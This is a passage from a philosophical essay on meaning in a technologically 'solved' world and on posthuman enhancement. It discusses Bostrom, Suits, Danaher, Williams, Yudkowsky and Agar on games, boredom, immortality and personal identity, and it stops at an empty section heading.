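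Alexander finds some of this contrived. One person could promise to be miserable until a friend climbs Everest, but that person could end the misery at any moment, so the friend is needed only because the person chose to need her. Wishes that nobody can revise are more robust. A dead grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her can't change her mind, and a machine can't do the remembering for them. The descendants could edit themselves to stop caring, but while they still care, they have a reason not to.

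Bostrom thinks many such reasons exist and calls them "quiet values". Honouring ancestors or making one's life beautiful as a whole may matter a good deal, but people overlook such values while there is pain to prevent and rent to pay. He expects people in a solved world to give them more weight. This is plausible, though a life built around these values would suit people who are moved by ritual and family history better than those who want to cure diseases.

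Even if all five defences succeed, life might still lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Hammerton reports Bostrom's reply that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. Bostrom develops his own theory, on which this can be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton considers the theory a reasonable contender, but points out that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how to weigh lost meaning against great pleasure, which we would need to know to judge whether the pleasure is adequate compensation.

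### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already given games a much larger role in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper plays all summer while the ant stores food for the winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he argues that work is self-defeating in principle. Prudent people sacrifice something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They try to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, ideally none. If they succeeded completely, they would have no work left, and Suits thinks they would spend their time playing games.

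Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka sets out the full three-part definition in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*.

1. Players aim at a goal that they could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, such as carrying the ball.
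3. Players accept the rules willingly, because the rules make the game possible.

In Suits's utopia, a farmer who harvested by hand would be playing a game, because he could have a machine whenever he liked. That isn't true of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine and would much rather have one. One of Suits's characters builds houses by carpentry instead of ordering them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), follows Christopher Yorke in calling such activities "games by default". Hunting and scientific research would also be games by default, and people would still play "games by design" such as chess.

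Suits goes much further than Bostrom. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) explains his argument that art, love and friendship would disappear from a world without scarcity, leaving games as the only worthwhile activity. Erspamer and Ridge also find a contradiction in his argument. Suits holds that the rules of a game must make players less efficient, and that people can be inefficient only in using a limited resource. His utopia has no limited resources, so by his own definitions nobody there could play a game.

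Suits later suggested that games create scarcities of their own, as when a card game allows only fifty-two cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this does not help, because the rules would have to forbid an easier way of winning, and someone who breaks the rules has not won at all. They suggest adopting Hurka's later proposal to define games by difficulty instead of inefficiency. A hole-in-one, for example, is hard no matter how many balls and hours a golfer has. With this change, the contradiction lies more in Suits's wording than in his idea.

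The triviality of games is a bigger problem, because the repair does not solve it. It makes no difference to the world whether a ball goes into a hole. According to Research Outreach, Deborah Vossen, a scholar of games, argues on behalf of the ants that people with nothing to do but play would feel that life was pointless and would end in "oblivion or delusion".

Hurka answers that an achievement can be valuable because of how someone reaches it, whatever the goal is worth. He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial calculation in which each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth 7 in total. If four of them instead serve two others, two for each, and those two serve the last, the first four are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the last one 7, for a total of 17. The total depends only on how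 the goals are connected, so it is the same whatever the final goal is. A hard game can therefore have real value, and Hurka adds that loving a difficult activity for its difficulty is a further good.

Hurka also concedes part of the objection. He accepts that of two equally difficult activities, the one that achieves something good is better, which is why people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suits's utopians could follow every step a doctor takes today, but they would not really be curing anyone, because pressing a button would have cured the patient anyway. Hurka compares this loss to the loss of compassion for real pain, which a perfect world would also lack. The comparison suggests that the loss is real but does not justify keeping a disease in existence so that doctors can feel useful. Hurka thinks a world of difficult games could still be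 better overall than any world that needs doctors.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that nobody today can know what these games would be like. Suits wanted people to start designing them now, but excluded games that are boring or involve wronging anyone. Yorke thinks this rules out boxing, which injures people; Diplomacy, which requires lying; and even chess, which people with endless time might exhaust. Yorke argues that people today are too culturally distant from this utopia to imagine the games that remain, so they have no good reason to accept it as an ideal.

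Danaher finds these standards too strict. Doctors in such a world could heal a boxer's injuries, players of Diplomacy expect to be deceived, and people could move to a new game when an old one became boring. But he doubts that necessity would ever disappear, because people who no longer had to struggle for food might struggle just as hard for status. That would give them purposes, though perhaps not ones anyone would want in a utopia.

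### Cyborgs or virtual worlds

Danaher thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and wants to hasten its end, as he explains in *Automation and Utopia is now available*, a summary of his 2019 book. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life threatens human well-being, because machines take over achievements, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. An outline of the book adds that machines turn people into recipients of well-being who no longer bring about change themselves.

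One response is a cyborg utopia, in which people merge with machines to keep up with them. The Dublin Review of Books reports that Danaher sees attractions in this, including space exploration and new forms of science and art. He rejects it because people would depend too heavily on technology and would still face a life of work, since they would in effect have to keep upgrading themselves to stay useful.

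He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people leave the running of the world to machines and live in virtual worlds that the machines sustain. He admits that this looks at first like giving up, but argues that much of what people call reality is already virtual. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he expects virtual worlds to allow many different utopias at once and to preserve human agency and some meaningful connection to the world outside.

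Cyborgs keep a part in running the real world by becoming less human, while people in virtual worlds give up that part but can stay as human as they like. Danaher's complaint about dependence also seems to count against the virtual worlds he prefers, because people there rely on machines for everything, including the world itself. Cyborgs at least control some of the machinery.

### What reviewers say is missing

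Much of the criticism of *Deep Utopia* is about its focus on human purpose. Davis complains that Bostrom never explores how non-humans would fare. She thinks humans who reached such a world would want to change, and that most of its inhabitants would be artificial minds and other new kinds of being. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson is likewise more interested in what far more capable creatures would do than in how someone like himself would pass the time among them.

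Bostrom told Greenberg that he deliberately set aside the ethics of digital minds and the problem of making AI safe so that he could ask what comes afterwards. Davis's complaint is also slightly too sweeping, because one story in the book is about a space heater that inherits a fortune. Its trustees gradually give it a mind, and it becomes superintelligent. The story ends with the question of whether they should have stopped if the heater had asked to remain a heater. Still, the book's main argument is about people. A mind built to enjoy whatever it does might never have a problem of purpose, and if most future minds were like that, only a minority would have the problem.

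Hanson also thinks the book reflects the values of left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. It says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, all of which other societies have prized. *Bayesian Investor* points out that Bostrom only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, although this may be a stronger answer than his main ones. The reviewer also asks what would stop the population from growing until everyone was poor again.

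The writer Calum Chace doubts that a solved world could exist, because solving a problem has always revealed new ones. But new problems would give people something to do only if humans could help solve them, and they couldn't if machines were better at that too.

### Limits on technology or changes to people

Family, tradition and games might be enough for many people. The problem remains for those who want their efforts to make a difference without someone else having to create a need for those efforts.

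Alexander's favourite idea in the book, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have places where utopia is suspended. Someone who wants to climb Everest at real risk could do it where no machine will come to the rescue. But a climber who falls into a crevasse may regret her choice and call for help. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never quite real, but refusing would mean letting her die when society could easily save her. Alexander wonders whether such places should be legal without a safe word. He also imagines a community like the Amish that farms by hand and goes hungry if the corn does not grow.

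If people kept out machines that could do their work better, their work would matter in the ordinary way, but only because of that limit. Somebody would have to enforce it, including on children who had never agreed to it. The work would give people a real purpose, but they could also go hungry.

The alternative is to change people so that they no longer mind not being needed. People might do this gently, through something like the meditation in Karnofsky's calmer world, or directly, by editing out the wish to be needed. They could be entirely content afterwards, but anyone who values purpose for its own sake would still think they had lost something. The more thoroughly the change worked, the less like present humans they would be. Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would differ significantly from familiar human life and might require people to give up some of their values. Those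 who want to keep both their purpose and their human nature may have to choose not to use some of the technology.

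## Lives of vastly enhanced humans

Some people would rather change human nature than protect it, because they think lives very unlike present ones could be much better. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008) presents their case in detail. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He focuses on three such capacities.

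- Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
- Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

An otherwise ordinary person who stayed fit and active until 300 would be posthuman, since one capacity is enough. So would the humans of Banks's Culture, and so would most of the Americans who told pollsters they would choose eternal youth, if they got it. The word therefore covers lives that people today would easily recognise as human, as well as lives they could hardly imagine.

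Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that most present humans could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He admits that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. He sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels.

| Level | Objection | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't be done | Nobody will ever be able to create posthumans |
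| 1 | It is too difficult or costly | Medical side effects, or money taken from more important work |
| 2 | It would be bad for society | Inequality, discrimination, or conflict between humans and posthumans |
| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human ones | A judgement about the value of the lives themselves |
| 4 | We couldn't benefit | Posthuman lives might be better, but it would be bad for humans to become posthuman or to create posthumans |

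Bostrom sets the first three levels aside and argues only against Levels 3 and 4. Level 3 is simpler because it only compares how well lives go for those who live them. Level 4 also raises questions about personal identity and the possibility that what is good for a creature depends on its species. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status, so a better life would not make anyone more important.

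### What people already want

Bostrom imagines one person being gradually enhanced. At first her sore knee heals, she remembers names more easily, and she can follow a long argument without getting lost. She still finds gossip magazines amusing but gets more out of Proust, and she plays the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. These changes are still within the human range. By her 170th birthday, she listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. She and her friends speak a language descended from English, in which they discuss thoughts and feelings that no unenhanced human could have.

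Few readers would object to healing a knee. To make the later stages of enhancement plausible, Bostrom argues that people already value these capacities highly, and that those who have the most of them still want more. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If frail people in their eighties and nineties want another year, healthy people presumably want it more, and Bostrom sees no age at which they would stop wanting it.

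Bostrom makes a similar argument about cognition. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, whereas an extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He thinks the musicians would still be as eager if they were in solitary confinement with their instruments and could gain neither money nor fame. He argues that it would be odd if every improvement within the human range were worth having but all those beyond it were worthless.

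The evidence about health is fairly good, though Bostrom notes that an irrational fear of death could distort the judgement of the very old. His evidence about cognition comes from anecdote and personal observation. He also acknowledges that cause and effect may be reversed, since people who badly wanted to be musical may have become musical by practising. Emotion is the hardest case, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom suggests that human brains may be unable to produce some valuable emotions, and that adults may fail to see their value, like children who can't see why anyone makes a fuss about romantic love.

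He does not present any of this as proof. People can want things that are not good for them, and even the best-placed judges today have never been posthuman.

### A larger range of possible lives

Bostrom's next argument does not depend on what anyone wants. It has four steps.

1. Present human capacities make a certain range of lives possible.
2. Posthuman capacities would make an enormously larger range possible, with more time to fill, more thoughts to think, more music to write and hear, and more emotions to feel.
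3. Only a lack of imagination would lead someone to suppose that the small range already contains all the best lives.
4. The larger range therefore probably contains some lives of very great value.

He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and comes back with news of plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Nobody has explored this land, but the tribe could reasonably expect to find something valuable there.

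The tribe could equally expect to find new dangers. The same increase in capacities allows longer imprisonment, more elaborate fears and kinds of misery that no human brain can produce. Size alone therefore supports the claim that the worst lives also lie outside the human range. Bostrom can accept this, because his first thesis requires only that some posthuman lives be very good. But the argument then gives no reason to expect a typical posthuman life to be better than a human one.

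A much larger range of possible lives may not contain much better ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that lives are drawn at random and that their value follows a bell curve. On average, the best of a thousand lives will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Drawing a thousand times as many lives therefore increases the best life's distance above the mean by only about half, and lowers the worst life by the same amount. If the best human lives are already near a ceiling on how good a life can be, the gain will be smaller still. A much larger range contains much better lives only if there is no such ceiling and extremely good lives are not too rare.

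People look for good lives and avoid bad ones rather than drawing them at random, which is the best reason to care more about the top of the range than the bottom. But they need to be able to tell which lives are good and to undo their mistakes. The tribe can send scouts who return to the valley and describe what they found, but someone who has altered her own brain may not be able to reverse the change, or may no longer want to.

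Mistakes could also do more harm than successes do good. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that an unskilled torturer with simple tools can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. This may be an accident of how humans evolved, and a civilisation able to redesign minds might correct it, but until then the possible harm from careless exploration would outweigh the possible benefit.

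Bostrom's earlier paper *Transhumanist Values* (2005) cautiously concludes that there may be something very precious outside the human sphere, and that this is a reason to develop the means to go and find out. It recommends exploring carefully and in small steps. The argument from size supports exploring, but to show that the exploration would probably succeed, Bostrom has to rely on the particular capacities he has chosen, since a greater ability to enjoy life is more likely to improve it than a random change to the brain.

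### Going further than the best moments

The argument from life's best moments, which Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* and Carlsmith's essay share, has roughly five steps.

1. In their best moments, people find that life can be far better than it usually is.
2. These moments happen because brains and bodies enter certain states, which differ from ordinary ones in some direction that people care about.
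3. Other physical systems could go much further in that direction than human brains can.
4. Going further would continue to make life better.
5. Much better lives than any human has had are therefore possible.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a trend can reverse. A bath becomes more pleasant as it warms from 20°C to 38°C, but at 90°C it would scald. Similarly, Bostrom thinks there may be a limit to how happy present humans can be for long without becoming manic and losing touch with the world around them.

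Bostrom replies that the limit may come from human brains rather than from happiness itself, and he proposes changing the brain as well as what it experiences. Pain makes people take their hand off a hot stove, but a different kind of mind that felt only bliss might learn such things from differences between greater and lesser pleasures. An experience that would overwhelm a human might seem merely "spicy" to such a mind.

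This reply shows that the trend need not reverse where it does for humans. We also have some reason to expect it to continue for some distance, because evolution shaped human brains to survive and reproduce, not to have the best possible experiences. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best experience a human brain can have were also the best possible one. But this tells us little about how far the trend goes. Expecting a life somewhat better than the best human moments is a modest extrapolation, while expecting one that exceeds them as the sun exceeds the word "sun" is an enormous one. The letter-writer's assurance adds no evidence, because the letter-writer is a character Bostrom invented.

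The letter suggests a way to test the trend without relying on such assurances. Its writer asks for three transformations, which match Bostrom's three capacities: making life secure against ageing and disease, expanding the mind, and raising well-being. The writer says each can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult, and urges people to go slowly with the third, since every emotion has a function and "fools will build fools' paradises". If life stopped improving, a civilisation that moved slowly might notice before it had gone too far.

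Carlsmith's doubt, that human values may be too small, is also about the fourth step. Minds could keep changing without limit while the changes stopped mattering. Someone who loves having five close friends might love having ten, but would probably gain nothing from having ten thousand, even with a brain that could keep track of them all. If people care about joy, beauty and understanding in the same way, they will gain much from moderate enhancement and very little from going further. No one has shown that human values are like this, but we can't rule it out by looking at the best moments of human lives, because they all lie in the range where more is still better.

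### Apes, bananas and goods nobody understands

Bostrom imagines apes who judge a new kind of life by how many bananas it would bring them, and Carlsmith suspects that people who hope for a healthier, richer and more peaceful version of the present are making the same mistake. This charge of parochialism is serious for anyone who thinks a human-scale utopia is the best possible future, but it doesn't apply to someone who merely thinks such a world would be very good.

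The comparison with apes also assumes that becoming human was an improvement, but that is a human judgment. An ape deciding whether to evolve could not have understood philosophy or opera, and it is hard to see what reason it had to want them. Present humans could likewise object that if they cannot understand the goods of posthuman life, they seem to have no reason to pursue them, and might as well seek more of what they already enjoy.

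Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. On this theory, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to desire it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. You may lack the faculties to become acquainted with some posthuman goods. They could still be among your values now, because your values depend on how you are already disposed to respond under those ideal conditions. People who pursued such goods would then still be following their present values.

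Lewis's theory explains how a good that nobody understands could matter to people today, but not whether any particular one does. A person perfectly acquainted with planet-sized thoughts might not value them. Acquaintance might also require changing her brain so much that her reaction would reflect the new brain more than what she cared about before. A child who is told about romantic love can trust adults who were once children, and the sage in Bostrom's valley has seen the plains, but nobody has yet seen a posthuman life. People therefore have a reason to investigate these goods, but a much weaker reason to give up familiar goods for them.

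Another objection is that posthumans would gain new goods but lose the old ones. Human art might bore them, and problems that once absorbed them might become trivial. Bostrom replies that people who learn to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans could take on harder problems. He thinks more capable humans already tend to find more projects worth pursuing. He explicitly assumes that posthumans would have a society suited to them, with other posthumans for company. His reply depends on this assumption, since a posthuman living only among humans might be very lonely.

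### Would a very long life become boring?

Even with plenty of challenges, posthumans might live long enough to get through all of them. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become intolerable. He took his example from Leoš Janáček's opera about Elin Makropoulos, a singer who drinks an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. By the end she is so bored that she refuses a second dose.

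Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give people a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see their child grow up. Wanting to eat when hungry is not a categorical desire, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (Gorman 2016) reconstructs the argument in what we can treat as five steps.

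1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires to pursue.
2. She will exhaust any particular categorical desire in a finite time.
3. Her character allows her to take a genuine interest in only a finite number of them.
4. If she lives for ever, she will therefore run out.
5. She will then be permanently and intolerably bored, and will have no reason to live.

The third step answers an objection from Aaron Smuts, who points out that people replace old interests with new ones all the time. On Gorman's reading, Williams can agree that the world contains infinitely many things to do. But a woman who took up oil painting only because she needed something to live for would not really care about painting. New interests have to develop out of who she already is, and she may eventually stop developing them.

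John Martin Fischer objects that mortal lives include boredom and are still worth living, so it is unfair to demand that immortal lives be free of it. Gorman replies that Williams is worried about a special kind of boredom, in which the person is right to feel that there is nothing to do. Elin is bored in this way, whereas a teenager who feels the same on a Sunday afternoon is mistaken.

Gorman accepts most of the argument but rejects the second step, because some desires never run out. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can succeed and then want the same thing again. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will always meet new people with new problems. Gorman is more skeptical of other suggestions. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines someone who wants to master every instrument and lives on as people invent new ones, but Gorman objects that a trumpet with a slightly longer bell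 would hardly hold her interest. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin propose repeatable pleasures such as fine food, music and sex. Gorman thinks these would help only if they stayed interesting, because people can be bored while enjoying themselves.

Forgetting might also help, since someone might enjoy relearning the piano after a thousand years away from it. But a thoughtful immortal would suspect that she had already learned it many times. Some people would find this funny and others unbearable, and Gorman thinks nobody can know in advance how they would react. Choosing immortality could therefore bring infinite good or infinite evil. Standard decision theory handles such choices badly, so Gorman advises great caution. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Mikel Burley goes further and argues that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

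Most of this uncertainty matters only if the choice is final. Janáček's elixir lasts for 300 years, and Elin declines to take more when she has had enough. Bostrom defines posthuman healthspan as a capacity that people could likewise stop using at any age. Even if Williams is right about eternity, a person could live for ten thousand good years and then stop. His argument also relies on human psychology, and posthumans might develop interests that no human character could support. But they would have to change a great deal to do so, and they might no longer be the same people.

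### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky has tried to work out what would keep a very long life interesting. He calls the subject Fun Theory, which the reference page *Fun Theory* describes as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. One of its questions is whether people would ever run out of fun. According to the page, critics of life extension routinely treat endless boredom as a conclusive argument against it.

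In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day after people have got used to it, not the moment they hear the good news. A poor and exhausted peasant would be delighted to learn that he never has to work again, but might feel differently two months later. Yudkowsky compares life to a video game, which does not always improve when it gets easier. He would therefore replace drudgery with better challenges rather than remove all effort.

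Challenges have to grow because people learn. A cleverer person sees the pattern in her experiences sooner, so she gets bored faster, but she can also take on problems she could not have understood before. Yudkowsky wants people to become smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot get used to their new intelligence. On this view, enhancement is part of the cure for boredom, whereas Williams's Elin lived three extra centuries with the same mind.

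Yudkowsky also thinks each person's life should keep getting better. People adapt to improvements, so a new sports car seems less wonderful after a month. Technology might remove this tendency, but according to a summary of his post *Continuous Improvement*, he worries that doing so would come close to tampering with boredom. He asks instead whether the universe contains enough fun for people to reach each new level before they tire of the last. If a life improved by 10% a year, it would be nearly 14,000 times better after a century and about 5 × 10⁴⁹ times better after 1,200 years. No one knows whether well-being can be measured on such a scale, but constant percentage growth would eventually exceed the limits of any physical mind. A life could instead keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts, though people might stop noticing.

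Some of Yudkowsky's other advice makes Bostrom's plastic utopia look less attractive. He thinks an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real even to people who never use it. On this view, the challenge would feel less real to the woman learning Italian even if she refused to install the language in her brain. Yudkowsky also warns against making humans share a playing field with vastly superior beings, and names Banks's Culture as an example of the problem. He would change people's surroundings before their minds, and prefers small changes to minds over large ones. This puts him closer to Karnofsky's gradual improvements than his hope for minds far beyond the present human range might suggest.

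Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that a much better future would partly frighten us. His example resembles Karnofsky's visitor from three hundred years ago. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life had improved by the early twenty-first century, but some of the improvements would disgust and alarm him. Yudkowsky expects that people today would react the same way to a good future, even one with no hidden flaw. He thinks writers' utopias are so dull partly because they are made safe and comforting.

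Yudkowsky tested the idea by inventing a world out of arguably good changes that offended him. People there do not discuss science in public, for the same reason they do not reveal the ending of a film, and there are no textbooks to spoil the pleasure of discovery. He had always loved science as knowledge that belongs to everyone, but he began to think that keeping it secret might have some merit.

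If he is right, a reader's discomfort is weak evidence against a posthuman future, but it is not evidence for one either. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments, and observes that very few of the changes that would disturb people are improvements. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified by the present, since parts of it may really be horrifying. People who grew up with those things may be poor judges of them, and posthumans could be equally poor judges of their own world.

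## Whether becoming posthuman would be good for us

A life can be excellent even if a particular person has no reason to want it. Bostrom gives the example of Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who compares himself with the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may agree that, by every standard he accepts, Haydn had the better life. But if someone gradually transformed Bloggs's body and mind into Haydn's, he would lose his memories, goals, skills and whole personality. The world would have another Haydn, but Bloggs would have gained nothing and might well have ceased to exist.

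According to Pugh and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Adams holds that people with good lives have reason to prefer those lives even to better ones, if the better lives would be "too thoroughly different" in their projects, friendships and attachments. If Adams is right, posthuman lives could be wonderful for posthumans and still offer Bloggs very little.

Bostrom thinks most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman. He answers objections based on personal identity, on people's commitments, and on the idea that what is good for humans depends on living a human way of life.

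### Whether the same person would survive

A woman who became posthuman could keep her memories, her goals and much of her personality, whereas Bloggs would have to lose everything that makes him Bloggs to become Haydn. This is clearest if all she gains is a longer healthy life. If a scientist were going to stop her ageing while she slept, she might worry that the procedure would fail, but not that she would never wake up if it succeeded. Bostrom compares her to a prisoner who expects to die in a day and receives a pardon that gives him another forty years. The pardon makes his remaining life more than 14,000 times longer, but he is still the same man.

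The philosopher Walter Glannon argues in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002) that a life much longer than the present norm would break this continuity and would be undesirable. His argument, supplemented here with some details from Bostrom's account, has four steps.

1. People have reason to care about a future self as their own only if psychological connections link that self to them now.
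2. These connections consist of memories that reach back and plans that reach forward.
3. They cannot stretch over 200 years or so.
4. People therefore have no such reason to want to be alive 200 years from now.

Bostrom rejects the third step. He says that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that technology might improve their memories. He also objects that Glannon's argument would imply that it is undesirable for a child to grow up, since adults remember nothing of infancy and small children make no plans for middle age.

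Even if the connections fade, they fade gradually. A woman of 199 would remember being 198 and could look forward to her next birthday, so she would never reach a point where she had no reason to go on. At most, the argument shows that a thirty-year-old has less reason to care about what happens to her at 230.

Changing the mind itself could do more damage. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a leading critic of radical enhancement, bases his concern on how memory works. According to Danaher's *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Agar thinks people organise their lives through autobiographical memories, which they reconstruct using whatever mental resources they have at the time. A vastly enhanced mind might reconstruct them differently, or find them too dull to bother with. A review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical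 Reviews calls this very speculative psychology, since enhancement could just as well strengthen people's links to their past.

Agar's concern is partly about what makes survival worth having. Davies notes in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar separates whether someone is still the same individual from what makes her continued existence valuable to her. Before enhancement, she badly wants to keep her memories and attachments. Afterwards she may care much less about them, so she cannot rely on her later self to look after them.

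*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a problem for people who hope to become posthuman by drastic means such as uploading. They usually argue that they could survive because a person is just a psychological or physical pattern, which a computer could continue. But Derek Parfit argued that if personal identity is no more than this, survival itself is not what matters. The theory that makes uploading survivable would then undermine the usual reason for wanting it. They could instead care directly about what continues, such as memories, projects and friendships, whether or not this counts as survival in some deeper sense.

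Bostrom lists seven conditions under which the case for preserved identity is strongest, and most of them describe continuities of this kind. We can apply them to a nurse who plays the cello in an amateur quartet with her husband. In one version, she accepts small improvements to her memory and musical understanding over eighty years, and lives with each one for a while before choosing the next. In the other, she wakes up one morning thinking a thousand times as fast.

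| Bostrom's condition | Small steps over eighty years | A thousandfold change overnight |
|---|---|---|
| The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones | Met, if she checks after each step | Could be met |
| It happens gradually over a long period | Met | Not met |
| She chooses each step freely and competently | Met, since she knows what the last step was like | Doubtful, since she makes one choice about something she cannot imagine |
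| She can still use her old capacities from time to time | Met, since she still plays in the quartet | Doubtful, since each bar might seem to last for hours |
| She keeps her memories and many basic desires and dispositions | Likely, though small shifts may add up | Memories could survive, but her desires are hard to predict |
| She keeps many of her relationships | Likely, since everyone has time to adjust | At serious risk |
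| The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | Likely, since she has always wanted to understand music better | Only if she already saw herself as someone who would do this |

The overnight change clearly fails only one condition, and Bostrom does not require a change to meet all seven. He also warns against judging technology more strictly than emigration or religious conversion, which can also be sudden. But the overnight change puts most of what the nurse cares about at risk all at once, and she cannot stop halfway.

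Going slowly gives her that chance but does not guarantee a good result, because after eighty years she might be as far from her starting point as if she had changed overnight. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, points out that dementia is more frightening if it comes on abruptly, but that people should want to prevent it even if it comes on slowly. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, whose political careers gradually turn their marriage into a convenient arrangement for impressing voters. They end up content and think their younger selves were naive, but if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had good reason to prevent it. The nurse should therefore occasionally compare herself with the person who took the first step, and not only with who she was last year.

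Some patients who received deep brain stimulation for conditions such as Parkinson's disease have already faced a small version of this problem. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) describes how the treatment relieved their symptoms, but they also acquired new traits, felt unlike themselves, and wondered whether a trait came from them or from the device. Brennan suggests that people who sought enhancement would be better prepared, because they would want their minds to change. This is reasonable, but they could want one change without knowing which others would come with it.

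### Promises and relationships

Bloggs might survive the change and still have reason to refuse it. In another of Bostrom's examples, Bloggs is so committed to his wife that he would never go against her most central wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could then be bad for Bloggs overall, even if it improved his health and understanding. But Bostrom thinks few people have commitments they could keep only by staying human.

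The easiest promises for a posthuman to keep would be promises to do something, such as repay a loan, finish a book or look after a sick parent, and a posthuman might well do these things better. Promises about how two people will live together are harder to keep. A couple who promised to grow old together cannot literally do so if one of them stops ageing, and an equal partnership may be difficult if one partner thinks a thousand times as fast as the other.

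Agar describes two ways enhancement might cause a marriage to fail. If only one partner greatly enhances her mind, she may find their shared interests too simple and come to relate to her husband as an adult relates to a child. If both enhance, their new interests may diverge. Davies is less pessimistic, arguing that a couple who both love Bach might move on to much more complex music but would probably still love music. Clever people also enjoy simple things, so an enhanced wife could share food, travel, sport and sex with her unenhanced husband, provided she had other outlets for her intelligence.

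Some relationships survive a large gap in ability, as when one partner develops dementia. Davies recognises that the comparison with enhancement has limits, since the partner with dementia needs care and may be less aware of the gap. He concludes that people who value their relationships have a reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

Longer life threatens relationships in a different way. Agar predicts that people who did not age would have so much to lose that they would stop taking everyday risks, such as driving to the cinema. Suppose the trip carries a one in ten million chance of death. Someone with forty years left loses about two minutes of life on average by going. Someone with a thousand years left loses about 53 minutes, and someone with ten thousand years loses nearly nine hours. On these figures, a good film might still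 be worth the risk to the person with a thousand years but not to the one with ten thousand. Davies doubts that people would behave this way, because they seldom think about such small risks. Young people already risk decades of life for excitement. Agar also says in his letter that his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.

### Clover, rhododendrons and human nature

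The objection about ways of life applies even if Bloggs would survive and keep all his promises. It would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, because a thriving clover is already doing as well as a thriving rhododendron. Nor would it be good for a fly to start looking and behaving like a raven. Perhaps humans likewise do well by succeeding in a human way of life, with its own relationships, roles and habits, and being posthuman is good only for posthumans.

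Bostrom thinks the analogy is misleading, because plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense. A clover "needs" water as a clock "needs" winding, to carry out its function. People also have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about under suitable conditions. A farmer ought to look after her crops while she farms, but this gives her no reason to remain a farmer. Similarly, humans need sleep, but that is no reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need it.

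It is also hard to find a function for human beings that supports the objection. If our function were to spread our genes, the best life for a man today might be to donate as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics. If it were to develop our reason, as a tradition going back to Aristotle holds, posthumans with better minds could fulfil it more completely.

This answers the botanical version of the objection well. But someone could agree that humans have no function and still argue, as Agar does, that becoming posthuman would make them lose things they care about deeply.

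### Agar's case for staying human

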